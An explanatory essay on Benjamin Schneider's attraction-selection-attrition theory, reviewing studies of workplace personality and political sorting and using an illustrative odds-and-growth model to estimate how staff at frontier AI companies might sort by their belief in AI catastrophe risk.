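# Attraction, selection and attrition at AI companies: how staff sort themselves by belief

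## What is the attraction-selection-attrition cycle?

The attraction-selection-attrition (ASA) cycle is the American psychologist Benjamin Schneider's account of how people in an organisation come to be similar. Certain kinds of people apply to an organisation, the organisation hires some of them, and those who fit badly leave. Schneider held that these steps, repeated over the years, make an organisation's people more alike, and that their shared character explains much of how it behaves. Psychologists have since studied the idea in banks, oil companies and utilities. It is also relevant to the few companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence, because their researchers disagree in public about whether the technology could cause a catastrophe, and the companies have different reputations on that question.

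Schneider gave the best-known statement of the argument in "The People Make the Place", a 1987 article that grew out of his presidential address to the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology. The argument began with a question from Chris Argyris, a colleague at Yale, who asked him in 1968 or 1969 how personnel selection could help an organisation function. Schneider (1989) recalled in *Professional Autobiography* that he had pursued the question ever since. Argyris was asking about the whole firm, whereas selection researchers, as Schneider saw them, tested individuals and treated each person's attributes as the only cause of how that person worked.

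The answer drew on a debate about personality. Walter Mischel had argued in 1968, at least in the strongest passages of his book, that circumstances govern what people do far more than lasting traits. Kenneth Bowers replied in 1973 that nobody can cleanly separate the two, because people choose the circumstances they enter. Schneider (1982), in *Interactional Psychology and Organizational Behavior*, repeated Bowers's objection that randomly assigning volunteers to conditions in a laboratory experiment removes the choice of setting they have outside it. People also choose their workplaces and are chosen for them, so an observer who credits their behaviour to a workplace's rules or pay scheme may have the causes backwards. Schneider therefore claimed in the 1987 article, as quoted in Jackson and Chung (2008), *The People Make the Place Complicated*, that "the attributes of people ... are the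 fundamental determinants of organizational behavior".

### The three stages

AURA Lab's *Attraction-Selection-Attrition Framework*, a teaching summary of the theory, uses a software start-up to explain the steps. The example begins with a few engineers who enjoy taking risks.

Attraction covers everything up to the job application. An engineer who hears that the start-up works fast and informally, and likes working that way, applies. A cautious engineer of equal skill reads the same advertisement and does not. The firm never rejected the cautious engineer and will never know of the loss. Schneider expects this because he holds that people like those who resemble them. Among the studies behind that premise, *ASA Theory* (Billsberry, 2004) cites Byrne and Nelson's 1965 review, which found that liking for a stranger rises linearly with the share of attitudes the two have in common. *Do People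 Make the Place?* (Bretz, Ash and Dreher, 1988) describes a study closer to working life, in which Tom (1971) asked people to describe themselves and the organisations they would most and least like to work for. Their self-descriptions were closer to their descriptions of the favourite. That is suggestive at best, since people may describe an employer they admire in the terms they like to use of themselves, and stating a preference is different from applying.

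Selection comes next. According to AURA Lab, the risk-lovers interview well because they sound like the team. Interviewers may favour them without intending to. They look for "fit", which Rynes and Gerhart, in a 1990 study of managers interviewing business graduates, separated into three judgments: whether the candidate resembles the interviewer, whether the candidate resembles the firm, and whether the candidate would do well in any firm. Only the second counts as person-organisation fit, which is how closely a person's values match the employer's. An interviewer who hires people like himself or herself therefore preserves the firm's character only if that interviewer is typical of the firm.

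Some filtering happens before personal preferences play a part. Bretz and colleagues point out that a firm that recruits from the same universities every year, with the same tests and cut-off scores, has already narrowed the range of people it will see. Other firms filter on purpose. Billsberry (2004), in *Selecting for Fit*, cites an account in which Toyota screened 50,000 applications for 3,000 jobs and put each person it hired through at least eighteen hours of tests, interviews and trial assembly work.

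Attrition completes the cycle. For example, a process-minded engineer gets through the interviews, finds that colleagues treat questions about documentation as a nuisance, and leaves within a year. Each such departure shifts the average attitude to process among the remaining staff, who conduct next year's interviews. Because of this feedback, Schneider described a cycle rather than three separate filters.

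When attrition happens depends partly on what recruits know about the job. Schneider (1983), in *Work Context Interactions, Work Climate and Turnover*, summarises an experiment in which Roger Dean and John Wanous followed 249 newly hired bank tellers for 43 weeks. Only some of the tellers received a realistic preview of the job. The previews did not change how many tellers stayed, but they did affect when the others left. Tellers with a preview tended to leave during the first three weeks, while still in training, whereas tellers without one more often left in the twenty weeks after training ended.

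AI researchers at rival companies share an occupation, so the attraction-selection-attrition cycle can explain differences between them only if something about the particular employer sorts them further. Schneider (2020), in *People Management in Work Organizations*, contrasts accounting firms with advertising agencies and asks readers to imagine a merger of Starbucks and McDonald's. But accountants and advertisers would differ even if every accounting firm were identical, because different people enter the two occupations. His example of Chrysler and Mercedes is closer to the case of AI companies, since both make cars. He attributes the failure of their merger to the different kinds of people in them, though he offers no measurement, and mergers fail for many reasons.

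### Founders

In Schneider's account, the cycle starts with a founder who sets up a firm for some purpose. That purpose attracts the first recruits, and the founder chooses among them. These few people then decide how the firm pays, what it builds and whom it promotes, and the next applicants respond to those choices. In the start-up, the founders' taste for risk shaped the first few hires, whose choices then influenced who joined later, without anyone adopting a policy against caution.

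In his 1983 summary, Schneider treated a firm's goals, technology and structure as outcomes of the people in the firm and the choices they make. Managers tend to think of them instead as things a firm has and fits people into. On Schneider's account, a founder's preferences can outlast the founder, because the people who carry them on need never have met the founder. When Schneider, Harold Goldstein and D. Brent Smith published an update of the theory in 1995, they could offer only indirect support for this part of it.

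### The homogeneity hypothesis

The homogeneity hypothesis is the prediction that the ASA cycle narrows the range of personalities, values or views inside an organisation over time. Because the prediction is about change, finding that a firm's staff are similar at one point in time does not establish it.

Bretz and Dreher (1990), in *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis*, note that narrowing can also mean either that the people who stay have a different average from the group that entered, or that they bunch more tightly around the same average. A standard statistical identity connects the two. For any trait that a researcher can score, the total variance across the workers of several firms equals the average variance inside the firms plus the variance between the firms' averages, with each firm weighted by its size. If a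 fixed pool of workers only moves between firms, the total stays constant, so any increase in the variance between firms' averages reduces the average variance inside firms by the same amount.

The cycle may produce only small differences between firms compared with the differences within them. If the average beliefs at two firms of equal size are half a standard deviation apart, a gap that a decent survey would detect, only about 6 per cent of the total variance lies between the firms and the rest lies within them. Two companies can therefore deserve plainly different reputations and still each employ nearly the full range of opinion.

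Schneider saw homogeneity as a danger. A firm of similar people does well in conditions that suit them, but its niche narrows over time. When conditions change, the people who would have noticed first have already left or never applied. According to Bretz and colleagues, he expected such a firm to stagnate, decline and eventually cease to exist unless someone counteracted the forces behind this process. AURA Lab's start-up has a mild form of this problem after five years, when it needs careful operators and cannot recruit any.

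Schneider's remedy in 1983 was to bring in and keep "newcomers who do not subscribe to organizational norms" and who push the organisation to change. The cycle discourages these people at every stage, so a firm that manages to hire them still has to stop them leaving. Jackson and Chung, reviewing research that mostly measured age, sex, ethnicity and professional background, report that mixed workforces have more conflict and higher turnover, but that researchers have also linked them to more innovation and better strategic decisions. In a single passage in 2020, Schneider urged senior managers to hire people who fit the company and to make their workforce representative. How much fit is too much presumably depends on how fast the world around the firm is changing, and in AI it is changing very fast.

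### Sorting and socialisation

The ASA cycle is one possible cause of sorting, the uneven spread of people with different views across employers. Another is socialisation, in which colleagues, training and daily work change a person's views after they join. Similarity among staff is therefore not proof that the cycle has been at work.

Schneider, Smith and colleagues (1998) acknowledged this in *Personality and organizations* when they derived the homogeneity prediction from both bodies of theory. Even the evidence that similar people like each other is ambiguous in this way. Billsberry cites Newcomb's study of an American women's college with a strong liberal tradition, where many students from conservative homes took up liberal attitudes to be accepted by their classmates. The students grew more alike without anyone having to leave.

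### From personality to beliefs about AI

Schneider wrote about psychological attributes such as personality and interests, and about people's goals and values. The 1995 update proposed that its predictions would also hold for demographic differences. Bretz and Dreher had already suggested that researchers would do better to study attitudes, values and interests than personality. A belief about AI, such as that it carries a serious risk of catastrophe, is even further removed from personality, and it changes the problem in several ways.

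Personality is fairly stable in adults, but a belief about a matter of fact can change quickly if the evidence is good enough. Socialisation is therefore a much stronger rival explanation when colleagues share beliefs than when they share personality traits. So is learning, since colleagues who work on the same unreleased model see the same results and may agree for that reason alone.

A belief about AI is also a belief about the employer's own product. A sociable person may prefer a sociable office, but sociability does not lead anyone to think the office's work is dangerous. Of two people who fear an AI catastrophe, one might join the company with the best reputation for safety, to influence how the technology develops, while the other might refuse to work for any AI company. Schneider's premise that like attracts like does not predict which choice a given person will make.

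Fit also becomes harder to define. Kristof-Brown (2005) defines person-environment fit as the compatibility that occurs when the characteristics of a person and a work environment match well, which leaves open what counts as the environment. Billsberry, studying applicants to British utility companies, measured fit against three sets of values: the organisation's values as its top managers saw them, the department's values as its employees saw them, and those employees' personal values. An AI researcher could easily fit with the safety team but not with the executives.

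The companies discussed here are frontier labs, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with the stated aim of making AI benefit humanity, and since ChatGPT came out in 2022 it has had a reputation for releasing products quickly. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and its leaders present it as the company that takes safety most seriously. Google DeepMind began as a London start-up in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with the Google Brain team in 2023, and it is known largely for scientific work such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Meta, the owner of Facebook, opened an AI research laboratory in 2013 and became known for publishing research and releasing models that anyone could download. Yann LeCun, the laboratory's first director and for years its best-known scientist, publicly dismissed the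 idea that AI threatens human survival.

Together, these companies employ a few thousand researchers at the forefront of the field. Outsiders sensibly listen closely to them because they have worked with systems that no journalist or legislator can examine. When many of them say that the technology is dangerous, or that it is under control, the public hears a body of experts agreeing. How strong that agreement is as evidence depends on how the group came together. Suppose eighty of a hundred employees at one company expect a catastrophe. If the company recruited on the strength of its worry about catastrophe, the result is partly evidence about AI and partly a product of recruitment, and the number alone doesn't separate the two. The same problem arises with a large majority of optimists at a company known for moving fast. Neither count includes researchers who consider the whole enterprise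 too dangerous to join, or those who find it overrated and stay at a university.

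## Does the cycle make organisations alike inside?

Schneider proposed his theory in 1987 without testing it directly, and the best-known test came in 1998. Schneider and colleagues compared the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator scores of about 13,000 managers from 142 American organisations in a broad mix of industries. The questionnaire scores people on four scales, including extraversion to introversion. Managers' scores differed between organisations by more than chance could explain, and the differences remained after the researchers allowed for differences between industries.

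In so large a sample, though, even a very small difference can be statistically significant. The researchers used multivariate analysis of variance, which tests whether the averages of many groups on several traits differ by more than chance would explain. With about ninety managers per organisation, the test would almost certainly give a significant result even if the employer accounted for only 1 per cent of the variance in a trait. The finding shows that organisations differ in their managers' personalities, but not by how much.

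Comparing firms' average scores also doesn't show how alike the people inside any one firm are. Oh, Han and colleagues (2018), in *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?*, raise this objection to all the studies that used the method. Suppose the managers of one firm average 60 on some scale and those of another average 50, while the scores inside each firm spread as widely as they do in the general workforce. The test would strongly support Schneider's theory, although neither firm's managers had become more alike. Differences between firms imply similarity within them only if all the firms share one fixed pool of workers, and in practice each may recruit from a different pool.

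Later researchers extended the finding from personality to values. *Embedding Leader Characteristics* (2005) reports a study of 467 employees and their chief executives in 32 organisations, in which members of the same organisation resembled one another in both. But the study covered about fifteen employees per organisation and, like the earlier research, measured them only once, so it could not show change over time. Researchers have to study each stage of the cycle separately to learn what it contributes.

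### Joining

Bretz and colleagues isolated attraction in an experiment with 211 students, most of them about to graduate and many already interviewing with employers. The students took a personality test that measured fourteen needs, including achievement and affiliation (friendly contact with others). They then watched two videos of campus interviews, each about five minutes long. In one, the recruiter described a firm that tied pay and promotion to individual performance, and in the other, a firm that offered profit-sharing, job rotation and long-term employment. The researchers told the students that the two firms were alike in reputation, location, salary and prospects, and asked them to choose between the two job offers.

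If people choose employers that resemble them, competitive students should have chosen the individualistic firm and sociable students the other. The 116 students who chose the individualistic firm scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on need for achievement. That difference explains 1.5 per cent of the variance and narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.076). The two groups were indistinguishable on need for affiliation. All fourteen scores together predicted a student's choice correctly only 60 per cent of the time, which could be luck, and neither group's scores were more tightly clustered than the other's. Bretz and Dreher report that when the team later combined the needs into broader factors, one difference was significant. Students who chose the individualistic firm scored 58 on orientation towards work, against 54 for the others.

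An experiment like this can understate or overstate how much fit attracts applicants. Students with little work experience may not know what working under a bonus scheme is like, and a pay system is a bland attraction compared with a cause or a famous founder. But the experiment also removed everything that normally competes with fit. Real applicants weigh salary and location, and seldom have two offers that differ only in the firm's character.

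Selection is harder to isolate, because researchers rarely see the people a firm turned down. Jackson, Brett and colleagues (1991) studied it indirectly in *Some Differences Make a Difference*, using the top management teams of 93 American bank holding companies between 1985 and 1988. They recorded members' age, length of service, education, military service and earlier work in other industries. On average, the banks filled 43 per cent of new places on these teams from their own staff. Banks that recruited more from within had teams that were more alike by 1988 in age, outside experience, military service and whether members had studied business, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.30. But lower-ranking team members who resembled their superiors were no more likely to be promoted to the top posts. Only 5 per cent of lower-ranking members were promoted, so the researchers had little chance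 of detecting any preference for similar people.

### Leaving

Attrition is better documented. Bretz and Dreher used the files of a multinational oil company that had hired 529 managers, professionals and technical staff between 1964 and 1966. The company had tested them early on for ten personality traits that it had chosen as important to it. Over the next fifteen years 355 of them left, mostly by choice. On all ten traits, early, middling and late leavers had much the same average scores as the 174 who stayed. The spread of scores did not shrink either, as it should have if unusual people had been leaving.

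Bretz and Dreher calculated that they had a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect that explained 1 per cent of the variance, and argued that they were therefore very unlikely to have missed one. Their figure is too high because they averaged the sizes of four overlapping groups (everyone hired, and those still there after each wave of departures), which counts the long-term stayers four times. With 529 separate people, the chance of detecting an effect that small is a little under half, and the chance of detecting one twice that size is about 80 per cent. The study therefore makes a large effect of personality on leaving very unlikely at this company, but it could have missed a slight one.

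Researchers without long-term staff records can compare newcomers with veterans instead. In *The Attraction-Selection-Attrition Model of Organizational Behavior and the Homogeneity of Managerial Personality*, Denton (1999) compared 87 women who managed shops for a book retailer. On three of the four Myers-Briggs scales, managers with more than five years' service varied less than those with under eighteen months, and on one of the three their variance was half as large. None of these differences was significant in so small a sample. On extraversion, the variance was about 60 per cent larger among the veterans. Denton also compared fifteen sales districts and found that those with longer-serving managers were significantly more uniform on one trait and significantly less uniform on extraversion. He explains the extraversion result by arguing that shop managers can succeed however sociable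 they are, so unusual ones aren't pushed to leave. With only fifteen districts, chance is at least as good an explanation.

Such comparisons have another weakness, which is that veterans and newcomers would differ if the retailer had changed its hiring policy, even if nobody had ever left. Denton also describes a 1991 study by Jordan, Herriot and Chalmers, which found that organisations differed in average personality but that senior staff were no closer to their organisation's profile than junior staff were.

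Evidence from banks gives the cycle only limited support. Jackson and colleagues found that mixed management teams lost more people over three years than uniform ones. Seven measures of how mixed a team was explained 22 per cent of the variation in turnover, though seven arbitrary measures would explain 7 or 8 per cent across 93 teams by chance. More importantly, the cycle depends on misfits in particular leaving. If a mixed team quarrels and loses members evenly, the people who remain are as mixed as before. How much individuals differed from their colleagues explained only 4 per cent of the variation in who left, beyond the effect of age, and it explained nothing detectable among presidents, chairmen and their deputies. Jackson and Chung later conceded that Schneider's model does not account for studies in which the make-up of a team matters and the position of the individual does not.

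Oh and colleagues addressed the problem of time by collecting personality data in several waves, which let them estimate the separate effects of attraction, selection and attrition. They found that staff within organisations became more alike and organisations became more different from one another, to varying degrees. Selection contributed most to the similarity within organisations, and attraction to the differences between them. Attrition was not the largest contributor to either, which fits the oil company's records. Staff converged most on extraversion, and organisations diverged most on neuroticism.

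The split between selection and attraction makes sense if interviewers everywhere like the same candidates, while applicants respond to what distinguishes one employer from another. An outgoing person interviews well at a bank and at a brewery, so both end up short of introverts and become narrower without becoming different from each other. If this conjecture is right, a difference in outlook between two companies has more to do with who applied than with whom the interviewers preferred or who later resigned.

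### Party loyalties

Bretz and Dreher's advice to study attitudes and values instead of personality is hard to follow, because few employers test staff on their attitudes or values. Many countries keep records of political allegiance, though, and in the past decade economists and management researchers have matched those records to jobs. Party loyalty resembles a belief about AI more closely than personality does, because it concerns contested public questions, people hold it fairly strongly, and colleagues can discover it.

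The most direct evidence that employers hire people like themselves comes from Brazil. Colonnelli, Pinho Neto and Teso (2022), in *Politics at Work*, linked party membership lists to records of private firms, their owners and their registered workers from 2002 to 2019. They compared workers and owners in the same industry and municipality and controlled for shared sex, race, age and education. Depending on the year, a party member was between 48 and 72 per cent more likely to work for an owner from the same party than for an owner from a rival one. Owners both hired more people from their own party and kept them longer. Workers and owners matched more strongly by party than by sex or race, and only the party match strengthened over the period.

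This pattern could arise even if owners did not favour their own party, since people in the same party often know one another. The researchers therefore looked at owners who changed party. Their firms promptly hired more members of the new party and fewer of the old one, although the owners' school friends and church presumably stayed the same. The researchers also asked 150 owners to rate invented CVs, promising to send them real candidates who matched their ratings. Owners gave higher marks to applicants whose CVs hinted that they shared the owner's party. In a separate survey, 29 per cent of owners said they considered a candidate's politics.

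This strongly supports Schneider's claim that whoever is at the top shapes the workforce, but the median firm in the data had three workers, so the owner probably did the hiring in person. The match was weaker in larger firms. Only about 8 per cent of workers belonged to a party, and these are the people with the firmest views. Firms with many of the owner's fellow party members also grew more slowly than similar firms with fewer. That is consistent with Schneider's warning about uniformity, but the same result would follow if owners passed over better-educated candidates in favour of fellow party members.

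Mismatched beliefs don't predict who leaves as consistently as the theory requires. Bermiss and McDonald (2018), in *Ideological Misfit?*, followed about 40,000 investment professionals in American private equity over ten years and inferred their politics from campaign donations. They expected people whose politics clashed with those of their firm to leave sooner. Conservatives in liberal firms did, but liberals in conservative firms were less likely to leave than the average employee.

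The researchers then interviewed some of the misfits. Bermiss explained in an article for the London School of Economics that both groups described the same discomfort and isolation but reacted to it differently. Conservatives were more averse to being out of place and held harsher views of their employers. Some of the others had found a reason to stay. One vice president said there was "no better place to proselytise than in a place full of nonbelievers". *Political Misfits in the Workplace*, published by Bermiss's own business school, Texas McCombs, argues that a person with a minority opinion can hope to change minds, whereas a lone extrovert cannot hope to convert the introverts. Interviews recorded afterwards cannot show that this is why people stayed, but the turnover figures still contradict the assumption that misfits always leave.

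The American data on ordinary workplaces cover far more people. Justin Frake, Reuben Hurst and Max Kagan matched voter registrations to online employment profiles for over 45 million workers. According to their abstract, reproduced in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Democrats are more politically segregated than are Republicans* (2026), the share of Democrats among a typical Democrat's colleagues is 11.7 percentage points higher than among a typical Republican's. Among workers in the same place, industry and occupation, the gap falls to 2.9 points, about the same as the gap between men and women measured the same way.

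That gap has a useful property. If everyone belongs to one of two camps, it equals the share of the total variance in allegiance that lies between workplaces:

gap = variance of the Democratic share across workplaces ÷ [p × (1 − p)],

where p is the Democratic share of all workers and larger workplaces count for more. Take two firms of equal size, one 60 per cent Democratic and the other 40 per cent. The average Democrat has 52 per cent Democratic colleagues and the average Republican has 48 per cent, so the gap is 4 points, and 4 per cent of the variance lies between the firms. The American figures therefore mean that roughly 12 per cent of the variance in party lies between workplaces, and about 3 per cent once place, industry and occupation are held constant.

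Chinoy and Koenen (2024), in *Political Sorting in the U.S. Labor Market*, found similar numbers among 34.5 million people. A Democrat or Republican was 10 per cent more likely to share a party with a co-worker than local party shares would predict. Where half of the local partisans are Democrats, a Democrat would have 55 Democratic colleagues in every hundred instead of 50. Controlling for details as fine as a worker's college, degree subject and neighbourhood reduced the excess to 3.7 per cent. Both teams relied on online CVs and voter files, so errors in those sources could have affected both results.

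Chinoy and Koenen also showed respondents pairs of job advertisements with different salaries and political overtones. The median partisan would give up about 3 per cent of annual pay for a similar job whose politics suited them better. Workers therefore do some of the sorting in the United States, but in Brazil the owners seem to do most of it. Managers from the owner's party earned 3.8 per cent more than unaffiliated colleagues there, whereas people who valued a politically like-minded boss for its own sake should have been willing to accept less.

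Frake and his co-authors also put the gap at 11.1 points in 2012 and 11.0 in 2024, so it barely changed in American workplaces while national politics grew more bitter. If the cycle reinforced itself without limit, the gap should have widened. Firms may well become more uniform as they age while new and more mixed ones replace them, which would keep the total constant. Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Smith's Reuben Hurst and Co-Authors Map Political Fault Lines* (2026) reports only a slight tendency for new hires to join firms where more colleagues share their politics.

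### Is it the employer, or something else?

Three quarters of the American party gap disappears when researchers account for place, industry and occupation. Occupation may also explain some of the similarity found in personality studies of organisations. Satterwhite, Fleenor and colleagues, in *A case for homogeneity of personality at the occupational level*, compared 6,582 people in eight organisations and eight occupations and found that people resembled one another within occupations as well as within organisations.

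Schneider answered with the second analysis in the 1998 paper, in which organisations still differed after he and his co-authors had allowed for industry. That deals with only part of the objection, because two firms in the same industry can employ different mixtures of engineers and salespeople. Jackson and Chung describe how such a mixture can mislead. If departments quarrel over budgets, and people in different departments also have different personalities, a researcher who records only personality will blame the quarrels on personality.

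Controls can also remove real sorting by belief. If a Republican becomes a pilot partly because the job suits conservative tastes, that is sorting by outlook, but holding occupation constant excludes it. The true extent of sorting by belief across the whole economy probably lies between the controlled and uncontrolled figures. The controlled figure is the relevant one when comparing employers who compete for the same specialists.

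A deeper objection is that the organisation itself may cause its members to behave alike. *When do people make the place?* (Chatman, Wong and Joyce, 2008) returns to the theory's roots in the debate over person and setting, and its title makes Schneider's claim conditional. If person and setting jointly produce behaviour, a firm with tight rules and intensive training can make very different people act alike, while a loosely run firm lets their differences show. Uniform conduct in the first firm would therefore not show that its people are alike.

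Schneider replied that the rules are themselves the work of the people who wrote them, but those people also work under competitors, regulators and inherited technology. Jackson and colleagues give stronger evidence. Bank executives' degree subjects, birth dates and military service are fixed before they join a management team, so colleagues cannot have caused the resemblance. Employer accounted for about 24 per cent of the variance in the executives' backgrounds, although teams this small would produce around 10 per cent by chance. Socialisation cannot explain the remainder, perhaps 15 per cent, though a bank's age or region could explain some of it. For political allegiance, which colleagues can influence, Chinoy and Koenen attribute most of the match between workers and workplaces to selection.

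The hypothesis is also hard to test, even with better data, because Schneider never specified which traits should converge. Bretz and Dreher point out that psychologists have thousands of measures to choose from, and Oh and colleagues add that founders differ, so staff may become alike in ambition at one firm and in sociability at another. A defender can always say that a null result came from testing the wrong trait. A positive result on one trait out of many also deserves little weight unless someone predicted that trait beforehand. The predictions Bretz's team made in advance about achievement and affiliation did poorly.

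### How strong an effect to expect in a new setting

The prediction is easier to state for AI companies, because their public disagreement shows which trait is relevant. Researchers at these companies share an industry and, for the most part, an occupation, and many live around San Francisco or London. The controlled American figure, with about 3 per cent of the variance lying between employers, is therefore the natural starting point. If half of all the researchers at two equally large companies think AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe, a 3 per cent share would mean that roughly 58 per cent of researchers at one company hold that view and 42 per cent at the other.

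There is good reason to expect stronger sorting than that at AI companies. Sorting was stronger among Americans with more at stake in politics. The gap was 14.8 points among political donors, compared with 11.6 among non-donors, and 14.7 among senior executives. *Check politics at the door?*, from the Ross School of Business, reports that sorting was also highest among highly skilled workers, who can be choosier about where they work. AI researchers are highly skilled, and many of them care a great deal about the question. Job applicants seldom know how an insurance company's staff vote, but they can learn what AI executives believe from interviews in which the executives discuss the dangers of their own products.

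The donors' figure, equivalent to a split of about 69 per cent to 31, is a reasonable upper guide, though a generous one because it includes differences of place and industry that hardly apply here. Other evidence points to a lower estimate. Evidence from the oil company and the banks suggests that departures do little to make a workforce more alike, and evidence on liberals in conservative private equity firms suggests that some dissenters stay because they disagree. The Brazilian owners had the most influence in tiny firms, so a founder's outlook may have mattered more when an AI company had fifty employees than it does with several thousand.

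None of these studies measured whether staff believed their employer's own product might be catastrophic, and a belief so close to the work could sort people more strongly than party does. Still, their results give a scale for judging surveys of AI companies. A difference of ten or twenty percentage points between companies would be ordinary. If 90 per cent of one company's researchers feared catastrophe and 10 per cent of another's did, about 64 per cent of the variance in that belief would lie between the two companies, more than five times the figure for party in American workplaces before controls.

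## How much sorting can small preferences produce?

Very small preferences can produce a split of 58 per cent to 42 between two companies, because each stage of the attraction-selection-attrition cycle acts on the result of the stage before. A simple model shows this by following concerned staff, meaning people who think advanced AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe, from the pool of qualified researchers into a company. The model's inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

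### Multiplying the three stages

The model works in odds, the number of concerned people for every unconcerned one. If 30 per cent of qualified researchers are concerned, the odds in the pool are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Now suppose concerned researchers are twice as likely as the others to apply to a certain company. The odds among its applicants are then exactly twice 0.43, however many people apply. That factor of 2 is the odds multiplier for applying. Hiring and staying have multipliers too:

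odds among staff = odds in the pool × applying multiplier × hiring multiplier × staying multiplier.

In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 qualified researchers, 3,000 are concerned. A fifth of the concerned researchers and a tenth of the rest apply to a company with a reputation for safety, giving 600 and 700 applicants. The company hires 15 per cent of the concerned applicants and 10 per cent of the others, or 90 and 70 people. A few years later, 90 per cent of the concerned recruits and 75 per cent of the others are still there, or 81 and about 53 people. The multipliers for applying, being hired and staying are 2, 1.5 and 1.2. Together they raise the concerned share from 30 per cent of the pool to 46 per cent of applicants, 56 per cent of recruits and 61 per cent of those who stay.

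At a company known for speed, concerned researchers might be 0.7 times as likely as others to apply, just as likely to get an offer, and 0.8 times as likely to stay. Multiplying the starting odds of 0.43 by 0.7, 1 and 0.8 gives odds of 0.24, so 19 per cent of the staff would be concerned even though interviewers showed no preference.

Those multipliers produce a lot of sorting. If the two companies are the same size, about 18 per cent of the variance in concern lies between them, compared with roughly 12 per cent for party allegiance across American workplaces before controls. Milder preferences also have an effect. If half the pool is concerned, the staff is 58 per cent concerned when all three multipliers are 1.11, 69 per cent when they are 1.3, and 89 per cent when they are 2. A researcher studying any single stage would usually miss an 11 per cent difference in how often two groups apply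 or leave. The experiment by Bretz and colleagues, with 211 students, was far too small to detect a difference of that size.

The same multipliers also have very different effects in different pools. Doubling the odds raises a share of 50 per cent to 67, but a share of 5 per cent only to about 10. At the safety-minded company in the example, 39 per cent of staff would be concerned if 15 per cent of the pool were, and 78 per cent if half the pool were. Any claim about how strongly a company sorts its staff therefore depends on an estimate of what qualified people outside it think.

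### Adding growth

A staying multiplier of 1.2 doesn't specify how long people have had to leave. If concerned staff leave at a continuous yearly rate *c* of 0.05 and unconcerned staff at a rate *u* of 0.15, about 5 in 100 concerned staff and 14 in 100 unconcerned staff leave within a year. Among people who joined on the same day, the odds that a remaining employee is concerned rise by a factor of 1.11 after one year and 2.7 after ten. A company's staff is a mixture of such cohorts, and the faster the company grows, the larger the share of staff who joined recently.

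Let *C* and *U* be the numbers of concerned and unconcerned staff, and let headcount grow at a continuous rate *g*. Suppose the mix of recruits is the same every year, and the company has grown steadily for long enough for the mix of its staff to settle. Both groups then grow at rate *g*.

1. The concerned group has to gain *gC* people a year on balance. It also loses *cC* people a year, so the company must hire (*g* + *c*)*C* concerned people a year.
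2. By the same reasoning, the company hires (*g* + *u*)*U* unconcerned people a year.
3. The odds among recruits are therefore (*g* + *c*)*C* ÷ (*g* + *u*)*U*.
4. Rearranging gives the odds among staff: *C*/*U* = odds among recruits × (*g* + *u*)/(*g* + *c*).

The fraction (*g* + *u*)/(*g* + *c*) is the staying multiplier. The table keeps *c* at 0.05 and *u* at 0.15 and starts from recruits who are 56 per cent concerned, as at the safety-minded company. Its last three rows use the yearly growth in research and engineering staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, as reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). Growth of 27 per cent a year corresponds to a continuous rate of 0.24, the natural logarithm of 1.27.

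| Headcount growth a year | Continuous rate *g* | Staying multiplier | Concerned share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.00 | 79% |
| 5% | 0.05 | 2.00 | 72% |
| 27% | 0.24 | 1.35 | 63% |
| 97% | 0.68 | 1.14 | 59% |
| 152% | 0.92 | 1.10 | 59% |

In every row of the table, unconcerned staff leave three times as fast as concerned staff, but at the highest growth rate this moves the concerned share by less than three points. When headcount grows by 152 per cent in a year, at least 60 per cent of the people there at the end of the year joined during it, and few of them have had time to leave. The mix in a fast-growing company therefore depends mostly on hiring. This is also true if concerned staff leave three times as fast as the others, in which case a company growing at 152 per cent a year would end up 54 per cent concerned instead of 56.

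A change in hiring also alters the staff mix sooner when a company is growing fast. If the company in the last row changed the kind of people it hired, its staff would move halfway to the new mix in about eight months. At 5 per cent growth, the same shift would take more than four years.

No company can keep growing at such rates, and departures affect the mix of staff more when growth slows. If the company in the last row slowed to 5 per cent a year, its concerned share would drift from 59 per cent towards 72 per cent over the following decade or two, even if it kept hiring the same mix of people. However, a threefold difference in leaving rates is a high assumption. At the oil company that Bretz and Dreher studied, leavers and stayers had much the same personalities, which implies a staying multiplier close to 1 at any rate of growth.

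### How people choose between employers

The model takes its multipliers as given. Economists have a longer tradition of explaining where such differences come from, starting with a 1951 article by A. D. Roy, whose argument Hotz (2011) sets out in *The Roy Model of Self-Selection*. Roy considered workers who could either hunt or fish. Each has some skill at both but can do only one, and chooses whichever pays them more. The people who hunt are therefore disproportionately those with more to gain from hunting than from fishing. Roy showed that this made economists wrong to presume that a fisher who switched to hunting would gain the difference between hunters' and fishers' average earnings.

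His point also applies to opinions. If 61 per cent of one company's staff are concerned and 19 per cent of another's are, moving a researcher from the second company to the first would not necessarily make that researcher 42 points more likely to be concerned. In the odds model, the move would not change the researcher's views at all.

George Borjas adapted Roy's model to migration in 1987. In his version, a Mexican worker moves to the United States if

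(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀ − *π*) + (*ε*₁ − *ε*₀) > 0,

where *μ*₁ and *μ*₀ are average earnings in the United States and Mexico, *π* is the cost of moving, and *ε*₁ and *ε*₀ are how far this worker's earnings would be above or below average in each country. All the earnings are in logarithms, so the differences are roughly percentages. What separates movers from stayers with the same averages and costs is the gap between *ε*₁ and *ε*₀. Skilled Mexicans tend to move if the same skills earn money in both countries and the United States rewards them more steeply. If the United States has the flatter pay scale, the less skilled tend to move instead. Borjas assumed that earnings follow a bell curve in logarithms. For Roy's original model, Honore and Heckman (1990), in *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model*, showed that most of the major implications survive under a looser condition on how skills vary.

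Sorting among AI companies therefore depends on how an employer compares with the alternatives. A researcher who fears advanced AI may dislike every company that builds it and still join the one they dislike least. Other things being equal, two companies with equally good reputations for safety would draw the same mix of applicants. A company could also lose concerned applicants to a rival that became more careful.

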